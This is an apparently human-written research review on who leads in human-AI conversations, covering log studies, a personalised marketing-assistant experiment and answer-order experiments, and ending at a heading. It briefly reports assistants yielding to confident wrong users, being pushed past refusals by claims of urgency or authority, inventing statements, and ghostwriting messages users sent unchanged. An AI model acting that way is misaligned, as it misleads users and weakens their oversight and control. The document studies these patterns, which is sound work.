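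Users can adapt an answer without critically appraising it. "Make it shorter and aim it at office workers" changes the output but would score only 2 on Kelley and colleagues' scale. Critique is closer to critical appraisal, and its share peaked at 18%, on operational tasks. At the highest stakes, the other published shares leave about 12% to 13% for critique.

At the highest stakes, adaptation dropped and the share of users who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. In their results, Shao and colleagues interpret this rise as a sign that users scrutinise output most closely before relying on it. In their conclusions, they worry that it may weaken human oversight "precisely where it matters most", because these users are changing and criticising less. Both readings fit, since someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may be looking for a flaw or preparing to sign whatever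 the assistant has written. The study gives both kinds of user the same label, and the researchers could not open the conversations to tell them apart.

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic researchers had a model check an earlier sample of 9,830 conversations, from one week in January, for 11 behaviours. These included acts of evaluation such as checking facts, pointing out missing context and questioning the assistant's reasoning. Users built on earlier exchanges to refine the work in 85.7% of the conversations. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the share among all conversations is presumably lower.

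Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, a difference of 14.7 percentage points. These figures imply rates of about 18% and 3%, so even among users who refined the work, more than four in five did not question Claude's reasoning. Part of the gap may arise because longer conversations offer more chances to question anything.

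Users gave more direction and less scrutiny when the assistant produced something like a document, an app or code. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format than users in other conversations. They were also 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. This is the clearest sign in the logs that users who lead more don't always appraise more, though the drops in scrutiny are small. A polished result may discourage questions, as Anthropic suggests, but people can also test an app by running it, which the chat doesn't record.

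### When the conversation runs into trouble

Vague requests cause problems later in the conversation. Shao and colleagues use "friction" for anything that slows users on the way to their goal, including misunderstandings, wrong output and rounds of clarification. The coding model labeled 49.7% of conversations as having friction. Most often, in 42.0% of those cases, the user and the assistant caused it together, when the user left something out and the assistant guessed wrong. The assistant alone caused it in 38.6%, and the user alone in 19.4%.

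Users responded actively in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Most often they corrected the misunderstanding directly, for example by supplying a missing file or pointing out a mistake. Others reworded the request. Passive responses included changing the subject and telling the assistant to sort the problem out itself. The model also labelled whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, learning or a better result.

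| What the user did | Friction productive |
|---|---|
| Challenged the assistant's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Tried to find out whether there was a misunderstanding (all such responses) | 67.1% |
| Corrected the misunderstanding directly (all such responses) | 61.8% |

Rewording the same request worked less well. Friction was clearly unproductive in 19.8% of the conversations where users changed only the wording, and in 40.4% of those where they removed an image and tried again.

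Challenging the assistant more would not necessarily help users. People who challenge its reasoning probably know more about the subject to begin with, and they may choose moments when the mistake is easy to fix. Some problems, such as a blocked image, are technical limits that no argument will remove. The coding model judged productivity from the transcript alone, so it could also have rated a conversation as productive when the assistant gave way to a confident user who was wrong. "Active" users also include those who invoked urgency or authority to push the assistant past a refusal.

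A user's tone is a poor guide to who leads the conversation, because a user can give a blunt order and then adopt whatever the assistant suggests. The model labeled 81.5% of users as blunt, meaning they wrote terse commands or bare requests, and only 0.4% as deferential in tone.

### Asking for advice and asking for work

The conversations from Claude.ai come from one company's customers, and most other large studies also rely on data that a company has selected. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, avoided this by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. These contained 202,590 conversations from between December 2022 and February 2026. They sorted the conversations with a scheme from OpenAI, in which "asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means having the assistant carry out a task,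 and "expressing" covers conversation for its own sake, such as talking about feelings.

Over three years, as these users became more familiar with ChatGPT, the share of asking fell modestly, the share of doing (handing ChatGPT a task) did not grow, and the share of expressing rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. The participants all did paid work on an online platform, and two thirds were men, so the shares don't describe whole countries.

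OpenAI's own study has the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It sorted individual messages from a far larger pool of users and concluded that ChatGPT is valuable mainly as support for decisions. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives the split as 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, with doing rising to 56% of messages at work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes asking as a growing category, but asking's share shrank slightly in the donated histories. The two studies cover different people and periods, and one counts messages while the other counts conversations, so neither refutes the other.

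Whether a message counts as "asking" or "doing" does not settle who leads. Nadia stays in charge when she writes "Write me three slogans," which counts as doing. When she asks "What should I charge?", which counts as asking, she invites the assistant to take over the plan. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's train dialogues, questions that called for a judgement usually passed the lead to the other party. If half of all messages seek information or advice, assistants are often invited to lead, but how often is unknown because the scheme does not separate requests for a recommendation from questions of fact, such as the date of a holiday.

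At the extreme, some users constantly ask the assistant what to do and leave the decisions to it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation gives users false beliefs, replaces their moral judgements or leads them to act against their own values. In one group of conversations, users relied on Claude to write romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. They asked questions such as "what should I say", apparently sent its wording with little or no change, and came back for the next message. Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. In another group, users called the assistant "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

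These users would seem to lead if we only counted questions, but they let the assistant decide both the plan and the wording. Such cases are rare. The most common severe form, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health than about technical matters. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference, which they don't regard as a problem in itself. A person may sensibly follow advice that serves her own values.

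Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that ratings capture what pleases people in the short term, or that some people have a lasting wish to defer. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from the rest, but the result is a reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence that users have kept control.

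### When the assistant asks

Shao and colleagues left out Anthropic's agentic products, which carry out long tasks by running programs and editing files. The assistant's questions matter more in these products because it can do a lot of work between human messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers one of them, the programming tool Claude Code, and reports how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification and how often users interrupted it while it was working.

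On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its reasons for stopping included offering the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), clearing up a vague or incomplete request (13%) and getting approval before acting (11%). When users interrupted, they most often supplied missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

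When an assistant asks the user to choose between approaches, the user makes the decision, but the assistant has set the options. Hardy and colleagues give their lowest grade for initiative to merely picking one of the options offered. A programmer who knows the project can reply that all the options are wrong, while another may pick the one marked as recommended. Anthropic counted how often Claude stopped to ask but did not report how people answered, and it cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

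Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions in advance and interrupted it more often. By default, it asked for permission before each action, but users could switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic explains that newcomers check every step in advance, whereas experienced users let the program work and step in when something looks wrong. Users who stop approving steps may therefore still be supervising. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have worked this way from the start. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a new default for several plans, in which a second program screens each action and the user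 no longer has to approve it.

Assistants asked far less in chat logs from a study a year earlier. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label turns in WildChat and in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the assistants did. Follow-ups include requests such as "Can you make it longer?" as well as questions, so the ratio measures who builds on the last message more than who asks. The assistants instead tended to give more than users had requested, which they did in 45% of their turns.

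For comparison, Shaikh and colleagues also looked at conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as these human assistants, who gave more than the user had asked for in only 5% of turns. Users corrected the human assistants in 3% of their turns, compared with 18% when they talked to AI assistants.

The programs asked for clarification in 2% of turns, a third as often as their users did. Shaikh and colleagues treat this as a failure of the assistants, but the people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The two groups differed in how often something went wrong afterwards. Human assistants may have needed fewer questions because their tasks were simpler, or because they guessed better. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the collections make direct comparison difficult. They tested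 their labels more thoroughly than the Claude.ai researchers did. Three of the researchers coded 108 messages from each collection by hand, reached an agreement of 0.71 after discussion, and found that the model's labels matched theirs reasonably well.

In a small study, *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025) describe the resulting pattern as "instruct, serve, repeat". They collected the conversations of students on a university course about networks, such as maps of trade between countries or influence between bands. The students had to get an assistant to generate data for a network with certain properties, such as one country being more central than any other. The researchers coded the students' prompts by hand and counted 249 general instructions and 239 specifications of the network, but only 57 explicit disagreements and 15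 explicit agreements.

The students led at almost every turn, giving long chains of orders, and the assistant complied without getting much closer to what they wanted. One student complained that a list of 100 connections was too short and asked for more. Saqr and colleagues see little collaboration in this, which they attribute to companies building assistants to follow instructions. The assignment also played a part, since it told students to make an assistant produce something to a specification, which calls for orders. The study does show that leading a conversation doesn't guarantee good results, as these students still lacked a partner who would ask what the network was meant to show. Developers have since tried to train assistants to ask more questions.

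### What the logs leave out

None of these studies can establish why users behaved as they did. Direct use is rarer when the stakes are high, but the people who bring contracts to Claude may be lawyers who would rework any draft, whatever the stakes. To separate the effect of the person from that of the task, a researcher would have to follow the same people across tasks of different importance or assign the tasks at random. Baek and colleagues also point out that logs contain the request and the reply but not what the user wanted, so nobody can tell from them whether a clearer request would have brought a better answer.

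Samples of conversations also give heavy users more weight. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected ChatGPT histories from participants, a quarter of whom had 15 conversations or fewer and a quarter of whom had 193 or more. In a random sample of conversations, someone with 193 counts about 13 times as much as someone with 15. If 72% of conversations are human-led, the share of people who usually lead could therefore be much higher or lower.

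The data also don't show whether the output users accepted was correct, so nobody can tell which users who accepted high-stakes output unchanged were accepting errors. Counts of friction don't fill this gap. Shao and colleagues traced 8.3% of friction to statements that the assistant had made up, but the coding model could report such a case only if something in the transcript revealed it. If an assistant invents a legal deadline and the user thanks it and leaves, the transcript shows no friction. Friction counts are therefore most likely to miss the cases where users accept output most uncritically.

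The logs don't show what users do after they close the window. Shao and colleagues note that people may edit the output afterwards, which would make unmodified use rarer than 13% to 21%. Anthropic's fluency framework lists 24 behaviours, and 13 of them, including being honest about the assistant's part in the work, happen outside the chat. Users occasionally come back and say what happened. Sharma and colleagues found some who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted for them, including some who wrote "It wasn't me." Those who were content with the message, or who never sent it, had no reason to come back and say so.

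## An experiment in which the user took over the asking

Kelley and colleagues randomly assigned each of 331 online workers in the United States to an assistant, which avoided one weakness of the logs. They measured who asked and who answered, and how critically users replied to the assistant. Users with a personalised assistant asked more and answered less, and language models rated their marketing campaigns higher. The researchers then had to address a rival explanation, that these users had deferred to a more persuasive assistant.

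### Three versions of one assistant

All participants reported some work experience in design, marketing or product management. They first filled in questionnaires on personality and mood and took short tests of reasoning, emotional intelligence and creativity, including one that asked for new uses for a brick. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind every assistant in the experiment, used each person's scores to write about 200 words on how they think creatively. A chatbot then interviewed them about their work, with up to ten questions such as "How do you typically approach convincing skeptical audiences?", and GPT-4o summarised the answers in another 200 to 250 words. The two texts made up the person's profile.

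The main task was to write a marketing campaign of 300 to 400 words for Cultivated, a fictional company about to sell lab-grown ribeye steak. The campaign had to cover the product's position in the market, its customers, the message, the sales channels and the measures of success. Everyone had an assistant that knew the company's description and a first campaign idea. Participants were assigned at random to one of three versions:

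- **Generic** (116 people). The assistant knew nothing about its user.
- **Personalised** (114 people). The assistant had the user's own profile.
- **Wrong profile** (101 people). The assistant had the profile of another participant. Kelley and colleagues call this version "partially personalized".

Participants spent 19 minutes on the campaign on average and sent the assistant 5.8 messages.

The researchers recruited 461 people and kept 331. Those they excluded included 65 people who used another AI tool, such as ChatGPT, and 42 who did not engage with the interview and the assistant. Some of these people had probably already encountered their assigned assistant, so excluding them may have undone part of the randomisation. For instance, if the generic assistant's questions led impatient people to switch to ChatGPT, the people left in that assistant's group would be unusually patient.

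### How the asking changed hands

All three assistants had instructions to ask "single, focused questions that match their thinking patterns", build on the user's ideas, check for agreement before moving on, and deliver the final text on request. The generic assistant was therefore following instructions when it interviewed its users. It also had more reason to ask questions, because it had to match the thinking patterns of someone it knew nothing about, while the other two started with over 400 words about a marketing worker. The generic assistant's users had just answered a chatbot's questions about themselves, and some may have been tired of answering.

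A language model labelled each turn, and the researchers compared the share of act and coordinate turns in each group. They report differences as β, the estimated gap between a group and the generic group. The table gives the gaps for the personalised assistant in percentage points, so β = 0.49 appears as +49.

| Who wrote the turn | Act turns | Coordinate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | +49 | −35 |
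| User | −13 | +19 |

All four gaps are statistically significant. The generic assistant tended to ask questions and its users to answer them, but these roles tended to reverse with the personalised assistant.

Users' turns probably changed because the assistant's did. When an assistant asks Nadia who will buy her lunch box, she replies "Office workers", which is an act turn. If the assistant instead writes three slogans straight away, she has no question to answer. Her next message might be "Make them shorter", which is a coordinate turn. "Make it shorter" is the first example of a coordinate turn in the coding model's instructions, and the definition closely resembles what Shaikh and colleagues call a follow-up. Users who "took over the asking" were therefore partly asking for changes to a draft they already had.

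The coding also misses some invitations to lead. Kelley and colleagues class "I'm not sure. What do you think?" as a request for clarification, a category they group with corrections. By Chu-Carroll and Brown's account, a user who writes this is offering the assistant the lead in both the conversation and the planning.

The researchers conclude that the reversal "empowers the human user to guide the conversation". The reversal does suggest that users had more control over the conversation, but they may have had less control over the plan, because a finished draft already settles everything the user doesn't mention. A finer coding of users' messages fits this concern. The share of messages that delegated was 11 percentage points higher among people whose assistant had the wrong profile than among people with the generic assistant (p = 0.006).

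People also wrote less with either of the two assistants with profiles. The published averages imply about 5 messages per person with each of them, compared with about 7.3 with the generic assistant.

### Better campaigns, according to language models

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the model behind the assistants, scored every campaign from 1 to 10 against detailed criteria. Campaigns written with the personalised assistant scored 0.59 points higher than those written with the generic one (p = 0.005, where p is the chance of a gap at least this large if the choice of assistant made no difference). The 95% interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. The average gap was 0.35 when four small models from other companies did the scoring, and 0.36 when three large models did.

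Human judges did not confirm the improvement. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, five online workers rated each campaign on a five-point scale. Their ratings did not differ significantly in overall quality, novelty, value, elaboration or feasibility, and the average for overall quality was 0.03 points lower with the personalised assistant. The revised version uses ratings by professionals, which also did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). The professionals rated a sample of 100 campaigns, which may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

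Kelley and colleagues attributed the online workers' result to the instructions, which contained only vague questions about "overall quality" and no detailed criteria. GPT-4o-mini also found no significant difference when given only these questions (p = 0.12). This supports their explanation, but it also means the gain depends on a particular checklist. The checklist rewards, for example, specific measures of success and use of the company's regulatory approval to build trust. A campaign can improve on these points without seeming better to a reader.

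The figure of 0.59 also overstates what a user gains from switching assistants. It compares people who sent equally many messages, but those with a personalised assistant sent 2.3 fewer, and each extra message went with a score 0.06 points higher. Without this adjustment, the gap would be

0.59 − (2.3 × 0.06) ≈ 0.45

This is still a gain, though about a quarter smaller.

It isn't clear who gains most from personalisation. In *CreativityBot*, an earlier conference abstract on 173 people doing the same task, Kelley and Riedl (2025) reported that it helped people with fewer marketing skills most (p = 0.04). Among the 331 participants, the estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

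Users of the personalised assistant rated it more highly than users of the generic assistant rated theirs. On five-point scales, their trust was 0.29 points higher, and their confidence that the assistant could do the task alone was 0.38 points higher. They also rated its feedback and assistance higher and were more willing to recommend it. Their higher trust raises the worry about deference, because people who trust an assistant more may check its work less.

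### Testing whether users had merely deferred

If the gain in quality had come from a more persuasive assistant getting users to accept its proposals, users should have appraised those proposals less. On the five-level appraisal scale, Kelley and colleagues found that users of the personalised assistant averaged 0.16 levels lower than users of the generic one (p = 0.08), and those whose assistant had the wrong profile averaged 0.13 lower (p = 0.16). Neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also found similar rates of corrective turns and no sign that the gain came through trust. They take these results as evidence against persuasion.

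The true size of the appraisal gap is uncertain, however. A p-value of 0.08 means that the estimate lies about 1.75 standard errors from zero, which is enough to work out an approximate interval:

standard error ≈ 0.16 / 1.75 ≈ 0.09

95% interval ≈ −0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.09, or −0.34 to 0.02

The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a drop of a third of a level, equivalent to one message in three falling from a reasoned objection (level 4) to a bare choice about specific content (level 3). To claim that the groups were equal, the researchers would have had to state beforehand how small a gap is negligible and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. The experiment was also too small to detect modest drops reliably. With this standard error, it had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 0.26 levels, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones.

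A sceptic could also argue for testing only for a drop, since that is what the rival explanation predicts. This one-sided test would halve the p-value to 0.04, which would count as significant. Choosing the test after seeing the data would be unfair, but the example shows that a small change in the analysis can turn "no significant difference" into a significant drop.

The grades are also hard to compare between the groups. Detailed answers to an assistant's questions earn credit for added knowledge, and the generic assistant asked more questions, so the personalised group's average could be lower even if its users were equally alert. But a full draft contains more to criticise, which could raise the personalised group's grades and hide a loss of scrutiny. An average per message also ignores how many messages people sent. If a quarter of messages were critical in both groups, a typical user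 would have made about 1.8 critical remarks to the generic assistant and 1.3 to the personalised one.

The comparison of corrective turns has similar problems. The supplement gives a rate 4 percentage points lower for both assistants with profiles (p = 0.13 and 0.11). Users of the personalised assistant made corrective turns 8.9% of the time, so if the 4 points refer to users, the rate with the generic assistant was about 13%. A fall from 13% to 9% would be substantial if real. The category also mixes disagreement with clarifying questions, repeated requests and changes of subject, so fewer corrective turns could mean fewer misunderstandings.

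The researchers tested the role of trust with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Trust accounted for only 0.03 points of the gain in quality (p = 0.46). But users can adopt a proposal because it sounds convincing or saves time, whether or not they trust the assistant in general. Another mediation analysis in the study is more consistent with deference. It attributes 0.20 points of the gain to "reasoning" (p < 0.001). The researchers measured this by asking users how they rated the assistant's feedback and help, whether they would recommend it, what kinds of thinking it had supported, and how confident they were that it could do the task alone. The answers show satisfaction with the assistant and confidence in it, but they are weak evidence of how well anyone reasoned. Users also gave them after finishing, so those pleased with their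 campaign may have rated the assistant higher for that reason.

In the personalised group, 64.5% of words differed from the assistant's version, compared with 80.5% in the generic group. For a campaign of average length (355 words), that means about 126 words in common with the assistant's version in the personalised group and 69 in the generic group. Either deference to the assistant or better drafts could explain the difference. Kelley and colleagues suggest that rewriting left users of the generic assistant less time for strategy, but participants had no time limit.

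The quality scores can't rule out deference, because deferring to the assistant could raise them. The researchers had GPT-4o write 100 campaigns without a human partner, and GPT-4o-mini gave every one of them 8 out of 10. Participants' campaigns scored 8, 7 or below 7, so most people did no better than the assistant could have done alone, and many did worse. Someone who asked for a complete campaign and handed it in unchanged would probably have got one of the highest scores. A group that kept more of the assistant's text could therefore be expected to score higher, even if its members contributed less.

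The evidence for real collaboration comes from creativity scores, which measured how far a campaign's themes were from those of the average campaign. Campaigns by GPT-4o alone were much more alike, scoring 31.8 points, compared with 53.7 for people with the generic assistant and 52.3 for people with the personalised one. Personalisation did not raise creativity overall, but it did among the best third of campaigns, by 20.5 points. This gain doesn't prove that users did more than pass on the assistant's drafts, because each personalised assistant had a different profile in its instructions, which alone could make the drafts vary. Comparing only the best third also means the groups are no longer randomly assigned, because the assistant affected which campaigns got into it.

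All of these tests are indirect, because the experiment neither varied nor measured persuasiveness. No group had an assistant instructed to argue more convincingly, and the researchers didn't record what participants thought before and after reading its proposals. They could have asked participants to choose a target customer before the conversation and checked how many switched to the assistant's choice. Experiments that vary persuasiveness are a better guide to whether it weakens scrutiny.

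The turn labels add further doubt because, as with the appraisal grades, Kelley and colleagues report no check of them by human readers. They state that they registered the design and the primary analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. But the first version of the paper does not contain the appraisal test. They seem to have added it after seeing the main results, so it is best treated as exploratory.

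### The assistant with somebody else's profile

Kelley and colleagues included the wrong-profile assistant to test whether a profile has to match its user. That assistant had almost the same effect as the personalised one on nearly every measure.

| Difference from the generic assistant | User's own profile | Another person's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, scored by GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | +0.56 |
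| Quality, average of four small models | +0.35 | +0.34 |
| Messages sent per user | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| Critical appraisal | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Replies that drew on the profile (percentage points) | +26 | +20 |

About 90% of users in both groups with profiles said the assistant seemed tailored to them, as did 72% of users of the generic assistant, which had no information about them. The two assistants with profiles gave replies that were hard to tell apart statistically, but both differed clearly from the generic assistant's.

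One reason may be that the profiles were almost interchangeable. A participant's own profile and the one the assistant received scored 0.88 on average for similarity in meaning, as measured by software, where 1 means identical. The participants did similar jobs, and GPT-4o wrote all the summaries to the same pattern. Their interview summaries differed more (0.69), but a description of one marketing worker is still a fair guess about another. If so, even a mismatched profile was mostly accurate, and the comparison was a weak test of whether fit matters.

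Another possibility is that any plausible profile, even one of the wrong person, makes the assistant stop interviewing and start writing. The generic assistant had no profile, so it had to ask questions to learn how its user thought. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some assistants the profile of someone very different from the user, such as a retired nurse with no interest in marketing, and give others an equally long text that isn't a profile.

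The near-equality of 0.59 and 0.56 needs the same caution as the appraisal result. By similar arithmetic, the interval for the 0.03 gap runs from about −0.4 to +0.5, so a matching profile could still help noticeably or even do harm. The wrong-profile group was also better educated, with 43 of its 101 members holding a postgraduate degree, compared with 28 of 114 in the personalised group and 27 of 116 in the generic one. This could have raised its scores, although its members had about as many marketing skills as the others. The imbalance may be due to chance or to when people took part. Kelley and Riedl's abstract describes the same task with only the generic and personalised assistants. If its 173 participants are among the 331, the wrong-profile group joined later, and the comparison with it is not fully randomised.

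A more direct test of fit is to vary the assistant's character independently of the user's. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), researchers measured each participant's personality and randomly set five traits of the AI partner, including extraversion and agreeableness, to high or low. This let them check, for example, whether an agreeable partner helps agreeable people more than disagreeable ones. They concluded that the pairing matters, but their instructions changed the AI's messages only slightly. The high and low versions of a trait differed by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations.

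Even a perfect test of fit would not show the effect of asking. In the marketing experiment, a profile changed how often the assistant asked questions, how complete its drafts were and how much users liked it, all at the same time. Kelley and colleagues found that users whose messages gave strategic direction produced campaigns that scored 0.40 points higher than those of users who worked out ideas step by step with the assistant. But users chose their own style, and people with a good plan are more likely to give directions. To isolate the effect of asking, researchers would have to keep the assistant's knowledge the same and change only who asks the questions.

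## Experiments on who speaks first and who asks the questions

In early experiments on the order of turns, researchers used a program that judged images as the assistant and varied whether people saw its answer before or after giving their own. In other experiments, they gave people a partner they could talk to and varied how often it asked questions and made suggestions.

### Giving your own answer first

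People who see an answer before they have thought about the question tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. When the assistant proposes $45 for Nadia's lunch box, she starts from $45. She may look for a reason why it could be right, find one, and stop. If she wrote down a price first, she would have to start from something else, such as her costs. If she wrote $60, she would see from the $15 gap that she or the assistant had missed something. Without a written figure, she might persuade herself that she had been thinking of about $45 all along. But she can also anchor on her own $60 and defend it against a better proposal.

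In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the effect of answer order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and red-flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output with the image. The other eight diagnosed each image first, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

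In their final diagnoses, radiologists agreed with the tool on 91% of findings when they saw its output immediately and on 89% when they diagnosed first. These figures are weak evidence about anchoring, because the tool flagged only 11% of findings and the form's default answer was "no". A radiologist who left every answer at its default would also have agreed with the tool 89% of the time. The gap was wider for flagged findings, with 71% agreement when radiologists saw the output immediately and 65% when they diagnosed first (p = 0.07, one-sided test).

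The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. The tool gave nearly equal confidence scores to findings just above and just below it, but flagged only those above. Radiologists who saw the output from the start marked 48% of the findings just above the threshold as present and 20% of those just below it. Those who diagnosed first marked 40% and 25%, so the flag affected them less.

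Diagnosing first did not make the radiologists noticeably better at telling the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. The follow rates below come from the radiologists' accuracy on the findings that experts were least likely to dispute. The last two columns show the calculated sensitivity (d′) and bias (c), where a more negative c means a stronger tendency to accept the tool's answers.

| Order | Follows when right | Follows when wrong | d′ | c |
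|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's output shown at once | 96% | 38% | 2.06 | −0.72 |
| Own diagnosis first | 94% | 34% | 1.97 | −0.57 |

The difference in d′ is far too small to be meaningful with so few radiologists. Those who diagnosed first seem mainly to have followed the tool less, whether it was right or wrong. This did not improve their results, because the tool was more accurate than they were (94% against about 90%).

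The group that diagnosed first also revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the tool. This fits the worry that people anchor on an answer once they have recorded it. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, but the group that diagnosed first rated the tool 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2 in the other group. The group that diagnosed first found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis feels like an interruption.

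Seeing the answer early did not make radiologists passive in every respect. For findings that needed immediate care, they agreed with the tool's flags almost equally often in either order (67% and 65%). When they marked a finding that the tool had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for the others. They all knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than at work.

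### Making people stop and think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested answering first as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement and push people to think while they decide. In the study, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals.

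The researchers compared three forcing designs with two designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one forcing design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then update their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, participants followed it in 64% of cases if they saw the suggestion immediately and in 48% with a forcing design. They adopted its complete answer, including the replacement ingredient, in 30% and 26% of cases, which was not a significant difference. The main comparison pools three forcing designs (answering first, waiting and clicking) that did not differ significantly from one another. The 16-point reduction can't be attributed to answering first, because waiting or clicking may have contributed as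 much.

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. On those meals, participants removed the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% with an immediate wrong suggestion, and 27% with a forcing design. Across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals with correct suggestions from about 72% to 67%.

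A rough calculation from these rates gives a d′ of 0.22 without forcing and 0.49 with it. With forcing, the online workers followed fewer suggestions, but unlike the radiologists, they also seem to have become somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad. The calculation treats a choice among about ten ingredients as a yes-or-no question, so only the direction of the change deserves much weight.

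The evidence that people dislike this friction is weaker than the summary of the experiment suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but not as significantly harder, less trustworthy or less appealing. Buçinca and colleagues base much of their case on the finding that participants who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. This correlation could also arise without any dislike of effort, because people who don't notice an assistant's mistakes have no reason to rate it lower.

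Forcing may also help people who enjoy demanding thought more than others. Among participants who said they enjoy it, the share of fully correct answers when the suggestion was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove, so the difference depends on the measure.

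These designs are harder to use in a chat. A form can hide its suggestion until the user has entered an answer, because everyone knows in advance what the user has to decide. Nadia, however, had asked for slogans, and she had no decision to make about the price until the assistant proposed one.

### Starting the conversation for the user

A more recent experiment used a language model and varied how the conversation began. Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, had 31 people write replies to questions about iPhones, such as whether an app's name can run over two lines. All of them had a document containing the correct answer. They worked in four ways, with a different question each time:

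- **Alone**, with only the document.
- **With an assistant**, run on GPT-4, which had the question and the document but waited for the person to write.
- **With an assistant that spoke first**, by listing key sentences from the document.
- **With suggested messages**, in the form of three buttons. These asked the assistant what it could do, to paraphrase the question, or to summarise the document.

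Another 106 people compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. The researchers turned these comparisons into ratings with an average of 1500, using the method used to rank chess players.

| How the reply was written | Average rating | Average of the best seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without a person | 1592 | 1592 |
| Person with suggested messages | 1525 | 1645 |
| Person alone | 1501 | 1617 |
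| Person with an assistant | 1486 | 1639 |
| Person with an assistant that spoke first | 1467 | 1623 |

Average ratings did not differ significantly between the four ways of working, so it made no clear difference whether the person or the assistant opened the conversation. But the assistant opened with extracts rather than a finished reply, which gave people less to anchor on. The experiment also had too few writers to detect a modest effect.

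Song and colleagues stress that the best replies by people with an assistant or with suggested messages beat GPT-4 working alone. This comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because it includes all seven of GPT-4's replies but only the top seven of 31 from each of the other groups. The published variance implies that ratings typically lay about 112 points from the average, so the best seven of 31 replies would average nearly 150 points above their group, however they were written. A fairer test would also have kept only the best of many GPT-4 replies.

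Participants asked for paraphrases more often when a button offered them. The researchers had added the buttons after a trial with 12 people, in which many didn't know what to ask and eight did not use the assistant at all in at least one task. Eleven people in that trial preferred a version that gave them something at the start, either highlighted passages (six people) or a complete draft (five).

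Suggested messages make it harder to tell who leads, because a designer writes the request and the user only sends it. Someone reading the transcript would credit the user with the initiative. One button inserted "What can I ask you to get help?", which invites the assistant to set the agenda.

### An assistant with more or less initiative

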